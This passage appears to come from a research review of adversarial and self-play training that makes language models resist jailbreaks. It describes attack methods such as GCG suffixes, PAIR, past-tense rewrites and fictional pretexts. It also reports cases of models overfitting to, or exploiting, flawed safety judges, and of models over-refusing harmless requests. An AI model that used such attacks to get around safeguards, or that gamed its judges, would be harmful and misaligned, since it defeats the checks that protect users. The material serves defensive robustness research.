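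Self-play improves both players in small steps. The attacker moves towards slightly better versions of its current attacks, whereas the attacker in the theorem can choose any prompt. If every small change makes its attacks worse, the self-play attacker stops improving, even if a very different method would work. Training then appears to have converged, although the players are not in equilibrium.

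Developers also restrict the attacker deliberately. They usually penalise it for moving away from a reference model, typically its own starting point, so that its attacks remain readable text. The best attacker under such a penalty, as Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, derived, writes attack x with probability

$$\rho^*(x) \;\propto\; \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

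Here ρ_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model writes x, r(x) is the attacker's expected reward for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, one extra unit of reward makes an attack about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, but an attack that the reference model would write once in 10²⁰ attempts would still almost never appear. At the equilibrium of this penalised game, an attacker without the penalty could therefore succeed more often than the penalised one.

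Cycling is another problem. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), self-play assumes that a player who beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls games with this property *transitive* and gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic exception. The three-family game is also not transitive.

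Self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In games with hidden information, it can oscillate and leave a policy that opponents easily exploit. Jailbreaking has hidden information, because the defender sees the prompt but not the intent behind it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) found that even for linear classifiers, adversarial training by alternating best responses may never converge, although the game has an equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

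The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an even mixture of all previous opponents. This prevents the cycles but means playing many games against weak opponents, so a later variant picks harder ones more often. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. It stores the defender's past failures and replays them, prioritizing those that still score badly and have been replayed few times.

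None of these remedies helps with a family that the training attacker never finds. If the attacker in the three-family game has found only A and B, the defender's best choice is to pick between those two preparations at random. A and B then each succeed 30% of the time, and C succeeds 60% of the time. The defender is in equilibrium with the attackers it trained against. Its measured attack success rate of 30% is lower than the 40% of the defender that is best against all three families, but its worst case is higher, at 60%.

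An imperfect judge has a similar effect. If the judge fails to flag some type of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so even a perfect equilibrium leaves that weakness in place.

### An early system that trained in rounds

Researchers trained attackers and defenders against each other before they had a practical way to update both continuously. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) started both models from the 65-billion-parameter language model LLaMA and ran four rounds of training. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and a reward model scored the defender's answers. The attacker then trained on its successful prompts, and the defender trained on its own safe and helpful answers.

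The share of answers that the reward model judged unsafe fell from 31.4% to 4.8% on human-written prompts kept out of training. On the attacker's new prompts, it was 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% over the four rounds. The co-trained attacker's prompts therefore suggested less improvement than the held-out prompts did, as one might expect from an attacker that adapts. But Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because too few attacks still succeeded to provide training data for the attacker, and they suspected that further progress would need outside attackers.

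The reward model used to score this test had also selected the training data. According to the reward model, the share of unsafe answers on the held-out prompts fell by 84.7%, but according to human raters it fell by 53.7%. Before training, the reward model flagged more answers than the humans did (31.4% against 17.2%), and afterwards it flagged fewer (4.8% against 8.0%). The defender may have learned to give unsafe answers that the reward model does not flag. However, the reward model also flagged about half as many answers as the humans did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Ge and colleagues had not trained with it, so it may just miss the subtler failures that remain in safer models.

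### Self-RedTeam against outside attackers

In September 2026, *ACEA* (2026) listed five methods that update attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Liu and colleagues applied an early one, Self-RedTeam, to Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama whose safety training had been undone. They trained the models on 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The attacker rewrote half of these requests, and the defender saw the rest unchanged.

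WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, labeled each prompt and each answer as harmful or harmless, and flagged answers that were refusals. The defender earned reward for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful prompts, and the attacker received the opposite reward. The attacker could therefore also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which discouraged the defender from refusing everything.

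Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from a model they had trained against a fixed defender. They also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no single tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how unevenly each attacker spread its attacks, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without. This supports the argument that a changing defender forces an attacker to search more widely, although 4.6 is still a small part of the 35.

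The defenders improved as well. On WildJailbreak's ready-made adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 49% for the 7B Qwen model and from 68% to 21% for Llama. The attack methods in this test were kept out of training, but the plain requests used in training came from WildJailbreak too. To isolate the effect of self-play, Liu and colleagues trained the 14B Qwen model both with self-play and on a fixed set of attacks. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37% with self-play and 51% with the fixed set. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with precomputed jailbreaks, the rates were 6.4% and 8.4%. Self-play gave no advantage on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks circulated online, where the rates were 10.6% and 10.4%.

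Three automated attackers that had no part in the training give a better test of the theorem. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt by trial and error. AutoDAN searches for effective prompts by optimisation, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. Their success rates against the 7B Qwen model changed as follows:

| Outside attacker | Before self-play | After self-play |
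|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 80% |

All three rates also fell for the 3B and 14B models, so the training improved resistance to attackers the defender had not trained against. But Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training. A developer who looked only at that figure would have expected almost every outside attack to fail. The attacker in training wrote one prompt at a time, which may be why X-Teaming's rate fell the least for this model.

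Overfitting to the judge does not seem to explain the gains. PAIR and AutoDAN used a separate classifier as judge, and X-Teaming used GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues retrained the 7B model with a different safety classifier and tested it as before, it did slightly better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 safety measures.

### Separate models and rewards that are not opposites

Paulus and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam should not use one model as both attacker and defender, since the same parameters must learn to write harmful attacks and to resist them. *MAGIC* (2026) separates the roles for a similar reason. Paulus and colleagues also reject Self-RedTeam's zero-sum reward. The attacker can earn it without finding a real jailbreak, by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

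In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The judge picks the better of two answers, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single answer. Because the attacker's and defender's rewards are no longer exact opposites, an equilibrium guarantees less. The attacker is still a best response, so no other permitted attacker could earn more against that defender. But a different defender might do better against its own worst-case attacker.

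In their derivation, which uses an idealised model that can learn a separate answer for every prompt, the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on which attacker sent it, so any attacker that covered every prompt would be enough. But a real network learns from a limited set of prompts and has to generalise, so the choice of training attacks matters.

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using attackers of the same sizes and larger models from the same families as judges. They then tested the defenders against PAIR and two other attackers not used in training, TAP and GCG. TAP is a tree search that, like PAIR, produces readable prompts. GCG uses the defender's gradients to optimise an often unreadable string that it adds to the request. Each rate below is the share of HarmBench test requests on which the attack succeeded. AdvGame's own attacker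 had ten attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Defender built on Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

PAIR and TAP, the two outside attackers that write readable text, did no better against AdvGame's defender than its own co-trained attacker. One would hope for this near an equilibrium, although two attackers are a small sample of those the threat model permits. GCG, whose attacks are not readable, succeeded more than twice as often as the co-trained attacker. The results on Llama were similar, except that TAP did somewhat better than the co-trained attacker. There, the co-trained attacker succeeded on 9.7% of requests, PAIR on 9.1%, TAP on 12.8% and GCG on 24.4%.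 AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam also disappears against GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited the method to readable attacks, reasoning that a filter for improbable text can stop the others. The co-trained attacker's low success rate is therefore evidence only about readable attacks, and a developer who wants to claim broader robustness has to test the filter too.

Attack success rates for the same defender can differ considerably between papers. Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen model that Liu's group had released and found that PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time, down from 45.0% for the original model. Liu and colleagues had reported 18.5%, down from 30.5%. The two papers also report different rates for the original model, so at least part of the gap comes from how the two groups ran or judged the test.

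Readable attacks can also expose a large gap in robustness. On Llama, AdvGame cut the success rate of WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 29.7% to 2.1%, but the rate for the DAN collection fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, built on the closely related Llama 3 8B, had DAN rates of 1% or less, although they reduced the model's general usefulness more than AdvGame did. On Qwen, AdvGame reduced the DAN rate more, from 36.3% to 10.3%.

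Letting the attacker learn helped in Paulus and colleagues' experiments, but self-play doesn't account for all of their method's improvement over other methods. When they repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned only to follow the required format, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. Changing other parts of the method raised the WildJailbreak rate more. It reached 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and 49.5% when the training stopped generating its text from a running average of each model's recent versions.

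The experiment with one-at-a-time scoring also shows how a weak judge affects training. In that run, both attacker and defender earned higher rewards on validation prompts than with the comparing judge, but the defender was less safe on every benchmark, so choosing a defender by reward alone would have meant choosing the less robust one. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues read as a sign that the models had learned to exploit its mistakes.

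### A strong attacker with few methods

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues made it work by first training the attacker alone, then alternating between attacker and defender updates every ten steps. Without the attacker's initial training, the defender quickly dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

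GPT-4.1 was the judge. It rated how well an answer matched the harmful request (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d), each from 0 to 10. The attack reward was

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

so an irrelevant answer earned nothing, however harmful or detailed. The attacker earned additional reward for prompts that were coherent and faithful to the original request. The defender earned 1 − 𝒜 on harmful requests and a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless ones.

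The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, and the team tried attackers of two sizes:

| Defender trained with | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

The larger attacker produced the safer defender on all four benchmarks, which fits the theory that a stronger attacker comes closer to a best response, but each row comes from a single training run. In a related experiment with three runs, the standard deviation was about 5 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 6 on DAN. The difference on DAN is well within that variation, but the ten-point difference on WildJailbreak is more convincing.

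Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their defender as matching AdvGame on HarmBench because both had a rate of 4.7%, but the identical figures do not show that the defenders are equally robust. AdvGame's figure comes from the earlier paper, where the original model had a rate of 31.6%, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 18.8% for the same model. Relative to these starting points, AdvGame reduced the rate by 85% and their own method by 75%.

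The attacker tended to settle on one kind of attack, presenting nearly every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers suggest this may explain the defender's weakness on DAN. They tried two ways to make the attacker's word choices less predictable. One produced more varied wording but lowered the attack success rate by about ten percentage points, and the other changed little. With both methods, the attacker still relied on a few fictional or professional pretexts. They therefore propose rewarding the attacker directly for new strategies.

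This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play keeps attacks varied, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured diversity in attackers that had trained against GPT-4.1, which did not change. Liu and colleagues also saw attackers collapse onto a single tactic when the defender was fixed. However, a changing defender is not always enough to keep attacks varied, as Wallace and colleagues found when they ran self-play with a single defender.

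Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training once the attack reward levelled off and kept that version of the defender, because further training risked overfitting it to the attacker's few strategies. They tested it only on collections of ready-made prompts, so their results don't show how it would fare against attacks that adapt to the finished model, such as PAIR, TAP or GCG.

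## What does testing on attack families left out of training show?

A test on a held-out attack family shows whether training against some methods also protects against others. In published experiments, it usually gives some protection, but very unevenly. One language model blocked one unfamiliar method every time but failed against another on 98% of requests. The result also depends on what the tester held out.

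### What a tester can hold out

Suppose a developer has trained a model to resist role-play jailbreaks written by one attacker. The test can differ from the training in several ways, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| New in the test | What a low attack success rate then supports |
|---|---|
| Attack strings | The defender has not merely memorised particular attacks |
| Goals | Its resistance extends to other things an attacker might want |
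| Tasks and domains | Its resistance extends to other settings, such as coding instead of email |
| Attack families | Its resistance extends to the other methods in the test |
| Attacker and its lineage | Its resistance does not depend on habits of the training attacker or its close relatives |

An attacker's lineage is the base model, training data and earlier versions it came from. Two attackers built from the same model may rely on the same phrasings and miss the same methods, even if they have different names.

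These are separate choices, so a test can be strict in one respect and lax in another. A tester can try a new family on the training goals, or use a new attacker limited to the old family. OpenAI's 0.05% for GPT-5.6, for instance, comes from using the old attacker in new environments. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a test was "held-out" until the developer specifies each of these choices.

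The list of what was left out of training should also include the judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set aside 410 of their 510 harmful requests for testing and asked developers not to tune on them. They also trained two judges from different base models, one for developing attacks and defences and one for the final test. On the same human-labelled answers, the development judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, with 26 errors common to both. A defender that learned to exploit the development judge's errors could therefore still benefit from more than half of the test judge's errors.

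### Leaving out one family at a time

A developer who knows of five attack families can estimate how well protection carries over by leaving out each in turn. They train five defenders, each on four of the families, and test each one on the family missing from its training. They also need two defenders for comparison, one trained on all five families and one with no adversarial training. The share of the protection that carries over to family *i* is then

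$$c_i = \frac{\hat{R}(\theta_0, f_i) - \hat{R}(\theta_{-i}, f_i)}{\hat{R}(\theta_0, f_i) - \hat{R}(\theta_{\text{all}}, f_i)}.$$

R̂ is the attack success rate, as before, and f_i is an attacker that uses family *i*. The defender θ₀ had no adversarial training, θ₋ᵢ was trained on every family except *i*, and θ_all was trained on all of them. If f_i succeeds 80% of the time against θ₀, 50% against θ₋ᵢ and 5% against θ_all, the share is (80 − 50)/(80 − 5) = 30/75, or 40%.

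The lowest of the five shares matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the family that works best. The design tests the training method rather than the released model, which will normally have been trained on all five families. The known families are also not a random sample of those that attackers will invent, so five good results do not give a probability of resisting a sixth.

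### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used nearly the reverse of this design in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained most of their 48 classifiers on just one of eight attacks and tested them on the others, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

Two of the attacks, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, are commonly used for training. The ℓ∞ attack caps the change to each pixel. The researchers reserved the other six attacks for testing. One was an ℓ₁ attack, and another warped the image. The remaining four were new. One altered the image's JPEG-compressed form, and three covered the image with simulated fog, snow or a pattern called Gabor noise. Each attack searched for the version of its distortion that best fooled the classifier. Random fog or snow, generated without this search, barely affected accuracy.

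Accuracy under different attacks is hard to compare, because an attack can look weak just because the tester chose a small distortion. One classifier seemed to resist warping until the researchers increased the amount of warping. They therefore tested each attack A at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, and scored the defender by

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

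Acc is the defender's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy a standard network reached at that size after training on attack A. A score of 100 means the defender resists the attack as well as a network trained on it. The mUAR is the average score over the six reserved attacks.

The results for classifiers trained on the ℓ∞ attack show how the usual test can mislead:

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on untouched images | Score on ℓ∞ attack | mUAR |
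|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild ℓ∞ training tripled the score on attacks the classifier had never seen. Beyond a limit of 8, stronger training raised the score on the training attack but lowered it on the others, so a developer who tested only the training attack would have kept strengthening the training and made the classifier less robust to the other attacks. The loss of ordinary accuracy does not explain the decline, because a classifier trained on a strong ℓ₂ attack had even lower accuracy on untouched images (68.3%) and still had an mUAR of 50.5.

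Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks together took twice the computation of ℓ₂ training alone and raised the best mUAR, the average score across the reserved attacks, only from 50.7 to 50.9. There was plenty of room for improvement, since networks trained on one of the reserved attacks scored above 80 on that attack. ℓ₂ training helped substantially against every reserved attack except fog, an exception the average doesn't show.

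Worst-case results reveal such weak spots. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier benchmark of defences designed for several attacks or for unforeseen ones. The best defence had a robustness of 3.3% against the attack that hurt it most. This result applies to image classifiers of that time, but it shows how far average robustness can be from robustness against a determined attacker.

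### Why more data does not close the gap

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let S be the set of attacks that the developer trains against, and T a larger set that contains S and that the real attacker can use. R_S and R_T are the defender's worst-case losses over the two sets, and R_S^m is the worst-case loss over S as measured on m training examples. The developer knows R_S^m and wants to know R_T. The difference splits into two parts:

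$$R_T - R_S^m = \underbrace{(R_T - R_S)}_{\text{unforeseen attacks}} + \underbrace{(R_S - R_S^m)}_{\text{limited sample}}.$$

With suitable training methods, more examples shrink the sampling part. They give no information about the other part, because every example comes from S.

The researchers then proved a bound on that other part. A classifier first turns an image x into a list of internal features, h(x), and then picks a category from the features. Their *variation* measures how far an attacker can move the features of a typical image:

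$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2\Big],$$

where T(x) contains every version of x that the attacker can produce. The theorem says that R_T − R_S is at most a constant times V(h, T). If even unforeseen attacks hardly move the features, they can hardly change the loss.

A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T), but can compute the variation over S. The guarantee extends to T if small variation over S implies small variation over T. That implication is plausible when T contains larger versions of the training attacks, but it fails when an attack in T changes features that no attack in S changes. Penalising variation over S during training did improve robustness to several image attacks left out of training, so the implication held for those attacks, but a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether it will hold for a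 new one.

### R2D2, a language model trained on one attack

Mazeika and colleagues were also among the first to successfully train a language model adversarially, using a method they called R2D2. They trained only against GCG, a gradient-based attack. Each attack took about 20 minutes to compute, too long to start from scratch at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved a few of them at each of the 500 steps. Training made the model more likely to refuse after these attacks and less likely to give the harmful answer.

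GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, previously one of the most robust models. R2D2 also resisted every other attack in the test better than Zephyr, a comparable model without adversarial training. But the improvement was smaller against the methods least like GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, later tested both models on 40 HarmBench requests:

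| Attack | Used to train R2D2? | Success against Zephyr | Success against R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 75% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | No | 60% | 0% |
| PAIR | No | 87.5% | 60% |

The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2, but both figures are far from zero. A developer who had held out only AutoDAN would have concluded that the protection carried over completely.

A much simpler attack did better than any of these. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense. R2D2 complied with 23% of the direct requests, and with at least one of 20 past-tense rewrites for 98% of the requests. Those rates use GPT-4 as the judge. A stricter judge put them at 21% and 56%, still a large increase.

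Xhonneux and colleagues found a likely reason. HarmBench phrases its requests as commands, and R2D2 had learned to refuse commands. It complied with only 17 of 40 harmless ones. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely, and the same change of phrasing got it to answer harmful requests. Rewriting a command as a question about the past also removes the command form. Future-tense rewrites worked almost as well on R2D2 (94%), so the tense itself probably mattered little for R2D2, though on most other models they worked much less well than past-tense ones.

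Some of the low attack success rates against R2D2 may therefore come from the model refusing a style of request, harmful or not. The standard usefulness checks had missed this. Several omit chat formatting, and R2D2 refused far less without it. A test on a held-out family needs harmless requests in the same style and format as the attacks, because otherwise a defender can pass by refusing every request of that kind.

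### Training on attacks that nobody could type

A language model converts each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), introduced by Xhonneux and colleagues, attacks these numbers directly. It shifts them, within a size limit, to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Ten such shifts replace thousands of trial prompts, and the whole training took about 1/299 as many model evaluations as R2D2.

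The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text, so every attack that a user could type belongs to a family left out of training. The training still protected against some of these families. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to 0%. PAIR's rate fell only from 90% to 77.5%, and on the small model Phi-3-mini it stayed at 40%. A variant of CAT that trains on preferences between answers reduced PAIR's rate to 7.5% on Mistral and 0% on Phi-3-mini. The training objective can therefore matter as much as the choice of training attack.

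*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial training searches hard around each training prompt but starts from too few kinds of prompt, so it misses, for example, harmful requests in the past tense or in another language. The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given the start of a harmful answer, the model fills in prompts that might have led to it, a technique called inpainting. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, kept the 16 most effective, and applied CAT to them.

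They tested the defenders on 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. "Best-of-N" in the table sends up to 1,000 randomly garbled copies of a request. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack worked, including repeating the plain request.

| Defender built on Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
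| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Inpainting prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Without the inpainting column, CAT would appear to nearly solve the problem. The table is also a small leave-one-out experiment, because CAT is roughly DAT without the inpainting prompts. CAT achieved (98 − 88)/(98 − 32), or 15%, of DAT's protection against inpainting.

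DAT's advantage in the last column needs the same scrutiny. Its training prompts were generated by inpainting, so the inpainting test gives it new requests but not a new attack family. Some of the requests may not be new either, since HarmBench and JailbreakBench both draw on some of the same earlier collections. On GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which neither method used in training, DAT and CAT performed about equally well on Llama. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, DAT did better on all three, with rates of 5%, 0% and 2% against CAT's 9%, 14% and 11%. This is some evidence of broader protection, though with 100 requests the four-point gap on GCG could easily be chance.

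Hu and colleagues did not test translated or past-tense requests, so it is unknown whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it. Their theorem does not answer this question because it only covers average loss. If the diffusion model imitates real prompts closely, the average loss on its prompts is close to the average loss on real ones, but an attacker can still pick a rare prompt that works.

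### Longer attacks of the same kind

Protection carries over more predictably when the new attack is a larger version of one used in training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attacks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to generate during training.

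They proved a result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. It has one linear layer and learns to fit a line from examples in its input, while the attacker distorts M extra examples at the end. If training uses M_train distorted examples and the test uses M_test, the bound on the worst-case error contains the term

$$N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4,$$

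where N is the number of undistorted examples. To keep this term constant when the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training.

This is an upper bound for a toy model, so Fu and colleagues checked the pattern on five real models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained the models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes.

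The pattern weakened when the attack method changed. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant on only some of the models, and for GCQ on Llama 3 it was zero. Two more suffix attacks almost never worked after training, whatever the length, which left few successes to correlate.

PAIR, which doesn't use suffixes, gave the clearest contrast. Training the model Vicuna with five-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 53%, but longer suffixes brought no steady improvement, and the rate was 55% at 50 tokens. A developer testing only with GCG would have seen robustness improve as the training suffixes got longer, but not that robustness to PAIR had stopped improving. DeepInception, which hides requests in fictional scenes, also uses no suffix, but its success rate fell from 76% to 0% once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens, a difference from PAIR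 that no one could have predicted from the family labels alone.

### When families overlap

One objection to these results is that a "held-out" family may not be new to the defence. Testers decide where one family ends and the next begins, and a training attack may already cover most of a family they count as separate. In 2022, Dai and colleagues gave the example of an earlier image defence trained on attacks limited by how different the image looks to a person. Its developers reported robustness to other attacks, such as recolouring and warping, but the training attack was stronger than all of these and covered a large part of them. Similarly, five differently named suffix attacks on language models may use only one or two methods.

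High carry-over can mean that the defender learned something general or that the two families are nearly the same. More training runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because the attack success rate on the held-out family would be low in either case. Before training, the tester needs to write down a description of each family that does not depend on the results, such as what the attacker changes and what feedback it uses.

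A developer could also check the average similarity in meaning between training and test attacks, as Hu and colleagues did for attacks from different methods. But low similarity doesn't prove that a family is new, because two texts can look different and still exploit the same weakness.

Overlap between the test attacks and the training attacks makes a low success rate weaker evidence of robustness, but a high success rate still proves a weakness. Inpainting's 88% success rate against CAT would be just as strong evidence of a weakness if inpainting resembled the training attacks.

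### When a held-out family becomes public

The other objection is that developers can train against a held-out family once they hear of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how easy this is. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other harmful requests. When the rewrites made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the attack still worked on 24% of the harmful requests, and the model refused only 6% of the harmless ones.

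This 0% was measured on new requests rewritten with an attack family used in training, so it doesn't show how the model handles other simple rewrites. A later model's score on the same test would be just as hard to interpret unless its developer disclosed whether the training data included past-tense requests.

The same paper suggests that when developers patch known attacks one by one, their models can remain vulnerable to new ones. GCG suffixes computed on another model, a known attack, worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewrites, a new attack, worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o, as scored by the same judge.

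Benchmark authors usually respond with rules. Kang and colleagues asked developers not to train on their six reserved attacks, and HarmBench has a similar rule for its test requests. These rules work only if everyone follows them. Developers can also train on tests of usefulness. Hu and colleagues point out that one rival defence scored well on XSTest, a test for needless refusals, after its developers had included XSTest in its training.

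Publication dates are easier to check than a developer's assurance that an attack family was left out of training. HarmBench and R2D2 appeared in February 2024 and the past-tense attack appeared in July, so the attack had no part in R2D2's design. A tester can likewise keep new families private until a model's training is complete. Each private family becomes less useful as a held-out test with use, though, because once a developer changes the training in response to a score, the family has influenced the next model even if none of its attacks entered the training data.

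Dai and colleagues (2024) accept that new attack families will keep appearing and propose measuring how well a defence copes with them. A *resilient* defence should limit losses when a new attack arrives, and an update should reduce those losses to the level for known attacks within a set time. The update must not weaken the defence's resistance to older attacks or its accuracy on ordinary inputs. By that standard, the GPT-3.5 experiment showed a quick recovery from one attack, but with many more refusals.

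## How is an attack adapted to a particular defence?

An *adaptive attack* is one that a tester designs or tunes using knowledge of the defence it faces. The tester starts by looking for that defence's weak point, which a tester who picks a held-out attack family does not do. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation, and they warn against testing only with the training attacker, however strong it is. Even if that attacker was once the strongest known, it probably no longer is, because the developers have tuned the defence against it.

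### Nine defences, then thirteen

The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers had claimed that these defences withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not lower the accuracy claimed for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

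One of the broken defences, *thermometer encoding*, failed despite adversarial training because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the classifier for a better one. The encoding turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, which blocks the usual gradient attack. Its developers therefore built a special attack for encoded images and trained the classifier on it. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under that attack but only 67% under attacks transferred from another classifier, which was already a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier with the real encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. Their attack lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% of the classifier that Mądry's group had trained without any encoding.

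By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 recent defences and circumvented all of them. Most of the defended classifiers ended up no more accurate under attack than a baseline model, though accuracy did not always fall to 0%. The attacks required no new techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an "adaptive" attack from a paper on an earlier defence without changing it to target the new one.

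### Adapting an attack step by step

One of the 13 defences shows the procedure well, because its developers had tested it carefully and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. It adds an adversarially trained detector for each image category to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector scores the image, and the system rejects it if the score is too low.

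The tester first states the assumption that the defence relies on. Here, it is that an attacker who makes the classifier choose a wrong category cannot also make the detector give a high score for that category.

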